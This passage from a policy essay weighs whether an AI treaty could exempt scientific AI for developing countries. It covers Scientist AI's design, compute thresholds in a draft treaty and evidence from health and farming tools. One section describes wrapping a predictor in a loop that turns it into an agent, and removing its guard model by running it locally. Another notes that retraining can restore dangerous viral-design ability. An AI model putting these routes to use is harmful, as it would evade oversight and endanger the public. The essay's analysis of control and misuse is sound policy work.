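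Dennis and her co-authors describe how this might happen. Leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that mainly protects their lead. Or they could make a generous offer, wait until a country depended on their models for public services, and threaten to withdraw the models unless it adopted some other policy. Even sincere safety rules can be coercive, for instance when a country may use shared compute only if it accepts monitoring devices inside the machines. They do not conclude that conditions are always wrong. They propose giving developing countries a real part in designing the benefits, together with credible assurances from the states and companies that control the technology.

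O'Keefe similarly wants recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and Trager and his co-authors want states without frontier AI on their organisation's board. These measures would improve the terms, but a say in these decisions is worth less to a country that can't walk away from the negotiations. If the leading states have already cut off its chips, its delegates will be negotiating mainly to get them back. The members should therefore agree on benefits and voting rights before they tighten any controls on outsiders, although the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips.

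Penalties for outsiders can be defended as self-protection. An airport may turn away a plane from a country that does not inspect its aircraft, even if the ban also pushes that country to start inspections. In the same way, members might refuse to sell large numbers of chips to a country that would let anyone build dangerous agents with them. They would have reason to refuse even if they wanted nothing else from that country.

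That suggests testing each penalty by asking whether members would withhold the item on safety grounds alone. Frontier chips might pass, but a malaria model and the modest computers needed to run it would not. Withholding those from a country that rejected the limits would be using sick people as leverage. The conditions placed on members need a similar test. Requiring a country to stop building uncontrolled agents follows from the purpose of the agreement. Dennis and her co-authors also mention conditions that would require a recipient to buy only the provider's cloud services or stop it from developing competing models. The cloud requirement has no obvious connection with safety, and the ban on competing models would have one only if those models were dangerous.

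The threat of withdrawal is harder to remove. O'Keefe points out that a state might accept chips and powerful models, leave the agreement, and use them to build what the agreement forbids. Members would therefore want to be able to take such benefits back, and recipients would have to live with that power over them. Scientific AI largely avoids this problem. A state that left the agreement with a weather model and trained forecasters would be no closer to building a dangerous agent, so members could promise never to withdraw either.

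## Whether scientific AI can be told apart from AI agents

The value of a promise never to withdraw scientific AI depends on how scientific AI is defined. If the definition is narrow, developing countries could give up the freedom to build agents and receive little beyond weather models. If it is loose, a company could avoid the limits by calling its agents research tools. The proposal for Scientist AI is a good place to look for a dividing line because it includes an unusually careful account of what makes a system an agent.

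### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A user gives the inference machine a question and a possible answer, and it returns the probability that the answer is true.

The world model keeps many theories at once and weights each of them:

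weight of a theory ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

P(data | theory) is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true, and L is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down. A theory gains weight by fitting the data, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

Suppose a health ministry asks whether a district will have a malaria outbreak next month. One theory explains past outbreaks by rainfall alone, and another by rainfall and the movement of seasonal workers. Both fit the records equally well, but the second takes one more bit to state, so the rainfall theory gets a weight of two thirds and the other gets one third. (A one-bit difference is unrealistically small, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the rainfall theory gives a 90% chance of an outbreak and the other gives 30%, the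 answer is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. A system that used only the rainfall theory would report 90%, which is more confidence than the evidence justifies. Real problems have far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the average.

Bengio and his co-authors say that agency depends on three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions a system can take. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, but companies usually add some by training it further on people's ratings of its answers.

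Proponents of Scientist AI argue that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to report probabilities, and it would have no goals. Its developers would train it on a fixed body of data, so that nothing it caused in the world could improve its score. It would remember nothing from one question to the next. Each question would have a single correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. Publishing an answer can still change the outcome, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so users could ask about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the answer.

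A theory might still contain a hidden goal, but describing the goal would make the theory longer, and ten extra bits would cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. This argument is strongest for a perfectly trained system, and no real network is perfectly trained. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than frontier models. They also want more research on whether agency could emerge despite the design.

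### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The Logic reports US$30 million, probably the same money in American dollars, and adds that the Gates Foundation has since made a major grant. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and test core components of Scientist AI at scale.

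The largest sum came from the governments of Canada and Germany, which committed C$300 million in September 2026. In February they had signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). BetaKit reports that LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

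LawZero has not finished building its Scientist AI. It has published designs and theoretical arguments, but no public test of a complete system appears to exist. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which will first serve as guardrails on other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini. Guardrails would not do scientific or medical tasks such as forecasting harvests or reading X-rays. The government money also comes with national aims. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help ensure that people build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms".

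An exemption that covered only Scientist AI would therefore be empty for now. Negotiators would need a definition that fits tools people already use.

### Three ways to draw the line

A treaty could define exempt AI by its architecture, by its use or by its degree of autonomy.

A definition based on architecture would follow Bengio's account and exempt systems trained only to predict, with no goals and no lasting memory. Inspectors could check the training records but would have to trust that the records were complete, because nobody can yet reliably read a system's goals from its parameters.

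A definition by use would exempt AI for listed purposes such as health, farming, weather and research. Officials already take this approach when they license exports, asking buyers to declare what they will do with a machine. A health ministry would find this definition the easiest to understand, but people could evade it simply by declaring a different purpose.

A definition based on autonomy would depend on how much a system does before a person has to approve the next step. Inspectors could count the actions between approvals in its logs. But a person can approve steps without considering them, like a clerk who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day.

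The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of system.

| System | By architecture | By use | By autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Exempt | Exempt for medicine and research | Exempt |
| Monsoon forecast model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chat adviser for clinicians | Not exempt if it runs on an ordinary chatbot | Exempt | Exempt while it only answers |
| System that runs laboratory experiments | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt only if a person approves each experiment |
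| Coding agent | Not exempt | Exempt when a scientist uses it for research | Not exempt |

A protein predictor or a monsoon model always qualifies as scientific AI rather than an agent, because it takes in one kind of data and returns a prediction, and people decide how to use the prediction.

The clinicians' adviser is a harder case, and it matters more to a country with few doctors. Almost every current chatbot has been further trained on human ratings, which, according to Bengio, gives it goals. An architecture rule would therefore ban the adviser even though it only answers a nurse's questions. Rebuilding it as a pure predictor could make it legal again, but nobody has yet shown that such a system would be as useful.

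The definitions classify the experimental system differently because it is an agent, but only in a narrow setting. It chooses a mixture of chemicals, tests it, reads the result and chooses again. Bengio and his co-authors think a narrow agent like this, such as a drug-discovery robot, might be safe to operate if it knows only its own field and can control only its own apparatus. They also describe a way to do similar research without an agent, in which a predictor would pick the experiments most likely to show which theory is right and people would carry them out. This would be slower, but laboratories that already employ technicians might lose little.

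The coding agent shows why use alone is a poor test. Scientists write a great deal of software, so an agent that plans, writes and runs programs has a legitimate scientific use, but the same agent could also search a bank's software for weaknesses. An exemption based on declared use would cover all five systems when scientists used them, so it would hardly limit agents at all.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

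A system that passes the architecture test can still become part of an agent. Suppose a thief has access to a very capable general predictor. He writes a short program that repeatedly queries it for what a skilled burglar would most probably do next, carries out the predicted action, and adds the result to the next query. The program supplies the memory and goal that the predictor lacks.

Bengio and his co-authors raise this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), published in July by LawZero and several universities, argues formally that their training method can produce honest predictions without an agent arising inside the predictor. The guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", and some such uses are planned. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an outer program that receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing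 a software patch. The predictor estimates the consequences, and fixed safety thresholds determine whether the action goes ahead, waits for a person's approval or stops. This arrangement uses the predictor to check the agent's actions, whereas the thief uses it to make plans.

The proposers' main reply is to place a second copy of Scientist AI between the user and the first. The second copy would estimate the chance that a question or answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if the chance was too high. Bengio and his co-authors add that the guard must be at least as capable as the system it checks. They also say that solving the problem will take laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

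The reply works when the operator runs both copies, the predictor and its guard. It fails when users run the predictor on their own computers, because they can leave out the guard.

A weaker defence is that an agent built around an honest predictor would at least have no hidden aims of its own, which is an advantage over an agent that might deceive its owner. But a person would still set the goal and might state it badly or mean harm, and the plans could still involve seeking power. Bengio and his co-authors accept that asking the system for plans could bring such dangers back.

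The objection that a predictor can be turned into an agent is stronger when the predictor covers more subjects. Someone could connect a monsoon model to a program that opens and closes irrigation gates. That system would be an agent, and a fault in it could flood a village, so its owner should answer to ordinary safety rules. But it couldn't write software, persuade an official or copy itself to another computer, because it models only weather. A general predictor covers all of these subjects. The objection is therefore weak for most scientific AI in use today but strong for Scientist AI, whose design inspired the idea of an exemption.

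### Dangerous answers

Biological models create a danger that does not depend on their being agents. A user who wants to make a disease more infectious needs only good answers from the model and can do the rest in a laboratory. Bengio and his co-authors list the design of biological weapons among the possible misuses of Scientist AI.

Useful and harmful abilities can be closely related in AI models of genes. In 2025, researchers in California used models from the Evo family, which learn patterns in DNA, to design working viruses that infect bacteria and might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics. Evo 2's developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make the model less useful to an attacker. But anyone can download the model, and later experiments suggested that further training on viral genomes could restore some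 of the missing ability.

Several partial replies are possible. An attacker still needs skill, equipment and materials, so governments can require companies that synthesize DNA to screen their orders. A hosted AI service can refuse suspicious requests. A protein-structure predictor gives an attacker much less help than a model that proposes new genomes, so a rule need not treat all biological AI alike.

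Leaving out dangerous data also disadvantages developing countries. The Institut Pasteur in Dakar makes a yellow fever vaccine, and a model trained on little data about viruses that infect people would be a poor tool for improving the vaccine. Researchers there would want the models that a cautious exemption would withhold, so they would need a way to qualify for access under published conditions, like those that could govern restricted models for cyber teams.

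The five cases and two objections suggest a definition with two tests. An exempt system would have to be competent only in a listed field, and a person would have to approve any action that could do serious harm. Models that can design or alter dangerous pathogens would need a separate licence, even if they had little autonomy. This definition would exempt the protein predictor and the monsoon model, and would exclude the coding agent. It would exempt the experimental system if its apparatus could not make anything dangerous or if staff approved each experiment.

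The clinicians' adviser would still fail, because a chatbot that can discuss a fever can usually also write software. Negotiators could exempt the service instead of the model, on the condition that an operator runs it, keeps it disconnected from other tools and is responsible for what it does. Whether poor countries would accept such a service raises the question of who holds the model.

### Hosted access and released weights

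A developer can share a model by hosting it on computers that the developer or a partner controls, or by releasing the weights (the model's trained parameters) for anyone to run. Google DeepMind has done both with AlphaFold. It published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and laboratories around the world adapted them. In May 2024 it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, with a daily limit on predictions and a ban on commercial use. Six months later it released the code and let academic researchers apply for the weights. Under those terms, a university in Accra could apply, but a drug company there could not use the weights in its business.

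With hosted access, the operator can refuse dangerous questions, notice when someone sends thousands of them, and repair a fault for every user at once. It can also raise the price, close the service or cut off a country. Clinics may have to send patient data abroad, and a district hospital with a poor connection may not be able to use the service.

Released weights avoid these problems. A meteorological office can run a forecast model on its own computers, correct it with its own records and keep using it if relations with the supplier's government break down. This is close to what the Group of 77 meant by "technological autonomy", and it addresses the South Centre's worry about dependence on one supplier. But if researchers discover a year later that a released model helps with something dangerous, every copy will still work. Users can also remove any safeguards by training the model further.

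Whether to release a model's weights or host it should depend on what the model can do. A monsoon model is useful to almost everyone and poses almost no danger, so governments have little reason to withhold its weights. The same is probably true of ordinary protein-structure predictors. The case for hosting is strongest for models that can design pathogens and for a powerful general predictor, because the safeguards that make these models acceptable work only while someone responsible runs them.

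This would leave developing countries with full control of the safest tools but only supervised access to the most capable ones. They could reduce their dependence if a regional centre in which they had a vote ran the model on its own chips under agreed safety rules. No single foreign company could then switch off a clinic's adviser. Developers might still refuse to send their most valuable weights to such a centre for fear of theft, and the centre would need staff and security that many regions lack.

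The choice is partly out of date for ordinary chatbots, because companies have already released capable ones. A treaty can govern the next generation but would have little effect on the copies people already have.

### What a draft treaty would permit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft of a treaty to limit advanced AI, has no separate rule for agents. It would limit the computing power used for training and the research that makes AI more capable in general, to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects such a system to lead to human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

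The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of older models above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need advance approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations.

Scher and colleagues leave a good deal permitted:

- Research on specific applications may continue, and the draft encourages it. Medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks are the named examples. Farming is not on the list, but a clause on "other specialized applications" would presumably cover it.
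- The treaty's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. Some of these could exceed even the 10²⁴ limit, under supervision.
- Existing chatbots and other models could keep running in data centres that inspectors monitor.
- People could keep using models whose weights developers had already released, because nobody could stop them.

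Many of the permitted activities would suit a poor country well. Adapting an existing chatbot to local medicine, for example, would need no permission from the treaty body because it takes little computing power. Training a 70-billion-parameter model further on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili medical text would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a twentieth of the level at which approval is required.

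The treaty would restrict the training of larger scientific models. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins. A similar project would slightly exceed the ban's threshold and need an exemption. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each could veto an exemption. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every run in the middle band, in person and in writing. An Indian laboratory that wanted to train a large model for drug discovery would therefore need consent from both governments. India has refused this sort of arrangement in nuclear matters.

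Countries would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility that inspectors can visit. A national centre with 750 such chips, roughly what an equal share of the proposed $3 billion UN fund could buy, would be more than forty times that threshold. Its government could own the chips and hold the weights of every model on them, but could not run the chips unobserved. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from members. They could still rent computing power from members, although Scher et al. suggest that members could stop that too, and could cut off access to hosted models.

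Of the five systems, the draft would allow the protein predictor and the monsoon model, and the experimental system would probably count as robotics for a particular task. The clinicians' adviser could run on an existing chatbot, and so could a coding agent, because the draft allows existing models to continue whether or not they act on their own. Scientist AI at the scale Bengio hopes for would face more difficulty. It would be a general system, probably with a training run far above 10²⁴ operations, and the draft's strictest limits are on research into better ways to train general systems. Its developers would have to persuade both powers to exempt it as safety work.

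The permission for existing agents is also out of date. Scher and his co-authors allowed current models to keep running because, as of August 2025, these did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if developers trained dangerous systems before a treaty took effect, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone adopting the draft today would have to add a rule on running agents, which would require defining an agent, and the clinicians' adviser shows how difficult that is.

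## Whether permitted scientific AI would meet the demands

Doctors, farmers and researchers in developing countries already use several kinds of AI that an exemption would protect, so there is some evidence of how much guaranteed access would help. These tools often predict accurately and sometimes improve people's decisions, but far fewer studies have measured whether patients recover or harvests grow.

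### Health tools

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in Nairobi, where a tool named AI Consult reads clinicians' electronic notes at key points in a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The tool runs on a general language model from OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

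The doctors judged the care from written notes, so some of the gain may reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI also had an interest in the result. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in the share of patients who later said they did not feel better. Penda planned a randomised trial with PATH, a health non-profit, to measure patient outcomes.

Penda was also unusually well prepared. It had already used decision-tree reminders and an earlier language-model assistant, and it redesigned the process so that clinicians would not start ignoring the warnings. A rural dispensary with paper records could not match that preparation by downloading a model.

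AI Consult is a working example of the clinicians' adviser, so it would qualify for the exemption only if negotiators exempted supervised services.

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a simpler case because it can only take in an image and return a score for how likely the disease is. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended it since 2021 as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over. In Dhaka, researchers ran five such programs on the X-rays of nearly 24,000 people who had also taken a laboratory test. All five outperformed the local radiologists, and using them to choose whom to test could have halved the number of laboratory tests while finding at least 90% of cases.

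The Dhaka study measured accuracy, but a randomised trial in Blantyre, Malawi, came closer to measuring health. Researchers assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to ordinary care, to HIV testing, or to HIV testing plus a chest X-ray read by software. Among people who started tuberculosis treatment, the median wait was 11 days in ordinary care and one day in the X-ray group. Faster treatment helps patients and shortens the time in which they can infect others. But few participants had tuberculosis, so the trial could not show whether the X-rays saved lives. It also introduced the X-ray and the software together, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed.

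Trials like this are rare. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The Nairobi and Blantyre studies are among them.

Protein-structure prediction helps patients less directly. Drugs and vaccines work by attaching to proteins or teaching the body to recognise them, so it helps to know a protein's shape. In 2022, researchers at Oxford and their partners combined AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory imaging to work out the shape of a protein that the malaria parasite needs to reproduce inside mosquitoes, which let them see which parts a vaccine should target. In January 2025, another team published proteins it had designed with AI to block toxins from the venom of cobras and related snakes. Depending on the dose and the design, 80% to 100% of mice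 treated with the proteins survived a lethal amount of toxin. Snakebite kills roughly 100,000 people a year, mostly in Africa and Asia, and drug companies have little reason to invest in treatments.

These models only predict or propose, so they are not agents. A treaty body might still want to license the design model, since software that can design a toxin blocker might also help someone make a toxin. The malaria work improved knowledge of a target, and the venom work protected mice. Any resulting treatment will need years of human trials.

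### Tools for farms and schools

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers text messages forecasting the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined an AI weather model from Google with one from the European weather centre. After an early start, the rains stalled for about three weeks, and the forecasts warned farmers of the pause. Monsoon models like these would be exempt wherever negotiators set the boundary between scientific AI and agents.

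In telephone surveys in two states, roughly a third to a half of farmers said they had changed their plans, mostly in how they prepared land or when they sowed. Those answers describe decisions rather than results, and farmers may be inclined to give a government caller a grateful answer. A randomised trial in 250 villages in Telangana provides firmer evidence. Economists gave some farmers an early forecast of the monsoon's arrival, and those who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land, which saved them money on seed and labour in a bad year. The forecast did not come from the new AI models, so the trial supports early warning in general, but AI can make good forecasts cheaper and extend them to more places.

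*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper on sub-Saharan Africa, reviews evidence on farming advice by phone. Over one season, farmers who used an AI-enabled text-message service had crop yields 16.6% higher and farm incomes 23% higher than similar farmers without it. But the researchers matched users with non-users instead of assigning the service at random, and the keenest farmers may be the most likely both to sign up and to do well anyway. Randomised trials in five African countries found that digital advice raised yields by up to 15%, or by 20–30% when farmers also had complementary inputs. The 15% is the highest result, not the typical one, and digital advice need not involve AI.

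One of the largest measured gains comes from education. Schindler and his co-authors report that pupils in Nigerian secondary schools who used a chatbot tutor for six weeks improved about as much as they normally would in two years of school. This comparison makes the gain look somewhat larger than it is, because pupils in many such schools learn little in an ordinary year. Even so, the study measured learning itself rather than a model's accuracy. But a tutor built on a general chatbot is not scientific AI, and an exemption for health and farming would not cover it.

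### From a prediction to a benefit

AI software that reads X-rays can help a district clinic find tuberculosis only if the clinic has an X-ray machine, electricity to run it and someone to take the picture. If the software finds signs of the disease, a laboratory must confirm it. The clinic then needs several months' supply of drugs and a health worker who will visit if the patient stops taking them. The software is probably the cheapest of these, and the only one that an exemption would protect.

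Around half of sub-Saharan Africa's people lack reliable power, and about 570 million have no electricity. Some 35 million gain access each year, but population growth reduces the net gain to only 5 million. At that rate, connecting everyone would take more than a century. Among firms, 78% report routine outages, and the average loss is 8.4% of annual sales. In Geneva, the Group of 77 listed energy and research systems, along with computing power and data, among the gaps that cooperation should close.

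Poor connectivity limits some AI tools more than others. In 2024 only 38% of Africans used the internet, against 68% of people worldwide, and smartphones made up about 55% of the region's mobile connections. Farmers need only a basic phone to receive a monsoon forecast, because a central office does the computing. The World Bank recommends "small AI" of this sort, meaning cheap tools that work through text messages and voice calls. Chatbot tutors are harder to provide, since nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet, according to a Bank press release reprinted in Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

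Local data can decide whether a tool works. The World Bank found that government agencies name the quality and availability of data as their most common barrier to using AI. In Bangladesh, algorithms that used mobile phone records to identify poor people for assistance performed too badly to replace other methods. Even a safe predictor can exclude the people it should help. Language also matters. Schindler and his co-authors cite a finding that farmers are 60% more likely to adopt a technique when the advice comes in their own language.

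The main obstacle to benefiting from protein models is a shortage of laboratories and clinical trials. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but hosts fewer than one in twenty of its clinical trials. A researcher in Accra may find a promising molecule with a free model and then have nowhere nearby to test it. Computing power is also scarce, and only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have reliable access to what their research requires. The rest may wait up to six days for the result of a training run that a colleague in a G7 country gets in half an hour.

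In a recent deal, Cassava Technologies, an African company, and NVIDIA plan to install 12,000 processors in five African countries for $700 million. That is about $58,000 per processor, including costs beyond the chips themselves. At that price, an equal share of the proposed $3 billion UN fund would pay for fewer than 400 processors per country, about half the number that the chip price alone suggests.

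The WHO expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. AI can improve a nurse's decisions and spare a radiologist from reviewing scans of healthy lungs, but an AI adviser can't help a clinic that has no nurse. Guaranteed access to AI would therefore have to include power, equipment and salaries to help the poorest countries much. Donors have tried to provide these for decades.

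### What the World Bank and the IMF expect

The World Bank's claim of a century's development in a decade makes more sense when applied to particular problems, such as the lack of doctors or farm advisers, which AI could ease faster than training enough people would. As a forecast of income, it would be hard to believe. If income per person grows by 2% a year, it rises about sevenfold in a century, and the same rise in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year.

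The Bank's jobs estimates are more modest than its slogan. The Bank estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could make 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries.

The IMF paper has a forecast that readers can take apart. Schindler and his co-authors estimate the gain in productivity over ten years by adding up the following product for every sector of the economy:

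sector's weight × share of tasks AI affects × share of firms or workers using AI × saving per task

Suppose services have a weight of 0.5, AI affects 20% of their tasks, 10% of firms use it, and it cuts the cost of each affected task by 30%. The gain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. If 40% of firms used AI, the gain would be four times as large. Because the method multiplies fractions, one small fraction keeps the result small, however capable the technology is.

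About 77% of jobs in Sub-Saharan Africa have low exposure to AI, largely because so many people farm or work in informal services. Fewer than one in ten people there use AI. The paper therefore estimates that AI would raise productivity by 0.2% and output by 0.4% over the whole decade under current conditions. Martin Schindler, the lead author, told Reuters that a 0.2% gain was "a rounding error", as CNA's *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026) reports.

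The 4% figure that politicians and newspapers repeat comes from a more hopeful scenario. Wider use of AI in sectors such as manufacturing adds 0.3 percentage points of productivity, faster adoption adds 0.8, and better advice for farmers adds another 0.8. Together with the original 0.2, that makes 2.1%. The remaining 1.9 points, nearly half the total, come from assuming that investment will rise in step with productivity. That may be optimistic, because African start-ups raised about $2.2 billion in venture capital in 2024, and 84% of it went to Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

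The estimate also omits some benefits that matter to the exemption. Saving a child from tuberculosis with an X-ray program adds almost nothing to output within ten years. Schindler and his co-authors also leave out any lasting increase in growth from faster scientific discovery, though they think it possible. So the IMF figures probably understate the value of scientific AI for people's welfare, even if they are about right for the economy.

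### What falls outside the exemption

For several middle-income countries, the exemption's largest omission is office work. India's technology industry employs more than five million people, and well over a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced services. The World Bank reports that generative AI is already changing jobs in South Asia, especially in firms that serve foreign clients. Capable agents could go further and handle an insurance claim from start to finish, so an American insurer would no longer need an office in Manila.

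Limits on agents could delay those losses, and the Philippines might welcome that. The same limits would stop a software company in Bengaluru from building and selling the most capable agents. A scientific exemption would not help those workers or the company, since their work isn't scientific. Belize's prime minister included displaced workers in his warning to the General Assembly about badly governed AI, and some governments may care more about those jobs than about a better weather model.

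Public services would also gain less than they could. The World Bank finds that public administration has more tasks open to generative AI than other sectors do, particularly in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Tax authorities already use virtual assistants to answer citizens and software to choose whom to audit. A program that scores tax returns, like one that forecasts malaria, is not an agent, so limits on agents would not need to apply to it. But guaranteed access to scientific AI would not include it either, and a finance minister might value it more than anything the guarantee covers. Negotiators could easily fix this by adding public administration to the guaranteed fields.

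Governments with too few clerks might badly want agents that process pensions or permits without an official's approval. Depending on where the limit on agents fell, these governments might be able to keep today's systems but not buy better ones.

Developing countries also hope to build national AI industries. The World Bank advises them to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local needs and only later "advance" to building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. In the Bank's press release, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. If he is right, a cap on frontier AI would do most of them little harm for many years. But India and the United Arab Emirates are already trying to advance, and a cap would block the goal they care about most.

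The Bank found that the share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020, so the supply of free models to adapt is shrinking even without a treaty. Guaranteed access could help if it required developers to keep publishing the weights of safe scientific models, but it would not help a company that wanted to build a product from an open general model.

The exemption also doesn't change who owns scientific AI or settle who profits from it. Schindler and his co-authors warn that dominant platforms may take large profits and that hosting data and computing abroad raises doubts about service during a crisis. Indian farmers' forecasts came partly from models built by Google and a European centre, although India controlled how it used them. A Kenyan laboratory could discover a drug with a free protein model and still have to sell it to a foreign company that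 could pay for the trials. The Group of 77 calls data "a strategic resource" and wants developing countries to take a larger part in the data economy.

### How much of the projected gain depends on agents

Nobody appears to have estimated whether permitted scientific AI would meet developing countries' demands. Schindler and his co-authors do not separate agents from other AI. The World Bank distinguishes predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or assigns scores, from generative AI and from agents, but it has not published a figure for the growth each would bring.

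Both institutions' work suggests that little of the gain so far comes from agents. The Bank says that the visible improvements in public services "largely result from predictive AI algorithms", and that governments in lower-income countries rely overwhelmingly on this kind of AI. The IMF method counts tasks that existing AI can help with. It uses exposure measures that researchers published between 2021 and 2023, when capable agents hardly existed, so its inputs barely depend on agents.

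Chatbots are a different story, and the IMF figures give a rough idea of what is at stake in how negotiators treat them.

| Part of the IMF's high-adoption estimate | Productivity gain, percentage points | If the rules allow only narrow scientific tools | If ordinary chatbots also stay available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 | Mostly lost | Kept |
| Wider use in other sectors | 0.3 | Mostly lost | Mostly kept |
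| Faster adoption | 0.8 | Mostly lost | Mostly kept |
| Better farming advice | 0.8 | Mostly kept | Kept |

Under the strict rule, sub-Saharan Africa would keep roughly 0.8 of the 2.1 points. If investment shrank in the same proportion, output would rise by about 1.5% over the decade instead of 4%. Under the looser rule, it would rise by almost the full 4%. The difference, about 2.5% of output, is much larger than the entire gain the paper expects under current conditions. The difference could be even larger, because some of the farming advisers that Schindler and his co-authors describe run on generative AI and might fail a strict test.

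African growth over the next ten years may depend more on whether the rules let nurses, clerks and teachers keep using chatbots than on whether the rules cap the most capable agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow this chatbot use, since it lets existing models keep running.

The calculation gives little information about agents that do not exist yet. Recent studies have found that AI can make programmers almost 60% more productive, twice the saving forecasters usually assume, and agents may raise that further. They might also help small firms that cannot afford technical staff, which would raise the low adoption rate that holds down Africa's estimate. Limits on agents would delay those gains, but nobody has measured by how much. The loss would probably be small in Malawi, where most people farm and few have electricity, and much larger in India, which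 has millions of programmers and the means to use agents.

### Matching the exemption to the demands

The exemption suits health and farming well, but the demands made at the UN are mostly for the means to build, adapt and govern AI. For each of the seven demands, the table shows what an exemption would do alone and what it would do with guaranteed access to scientific AI, assuming the promised help arrives.

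| Demand | Exemption alone | With guaranteed access | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Untouched | Partly met | Training would reach people who run forecasts or read scans, but not necessarily regulators or builders of general AI |
| Compute | Untouched | Partly met | Many scientific models need little computing power, while countries want a basic amount for any purpose |
| Data | Untouched | Partly met | Adapting a tool would produce local datasets, but would not give a country control over how others use its data |
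| Finance | Untouched | Partly met | Software alone needs little money; power, equipment and staff need a fund that lasts |
| Technology transfer | Partly met | Partly met | Countries could keep and modify open scientific models, but would not receive frontier models or the know-how behind agents |
| Policy space | Untouched | Untouched | The exemption returns only some of the freedom that the limits take away |
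| A say in the rules | Untouched | Untouched | A country can have every permitted tool and no vote on what the rules permit |

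## Whether the promise would be kept

Guaranteed access could partly meet five of the seven demands, but only if suppliers kept delivering for years after developing countries accepted limits on agents. Governments have made similar bargains over nuclear technology, ozone-destroying chemicals, biology and vaccines. Five such agreements are the best available evidence on p, the chance that promised benefits arrive, but they are too few to estimate it numerically.

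### Nuclear technology for states without the bomb

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five members may keep nuclear weapons and all the others renounce them. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also promised one another "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with consideration for developing countries. They set no amounts or dates and created no fund.

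Much of the help has come through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. Its technical cooperation programme provides training and equipment in about 150 countries for work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and finding groundwater. Governments give the programme roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each country it helps. This help has been small, but it has been reliable because most governments make the payments even though they are voluntary.

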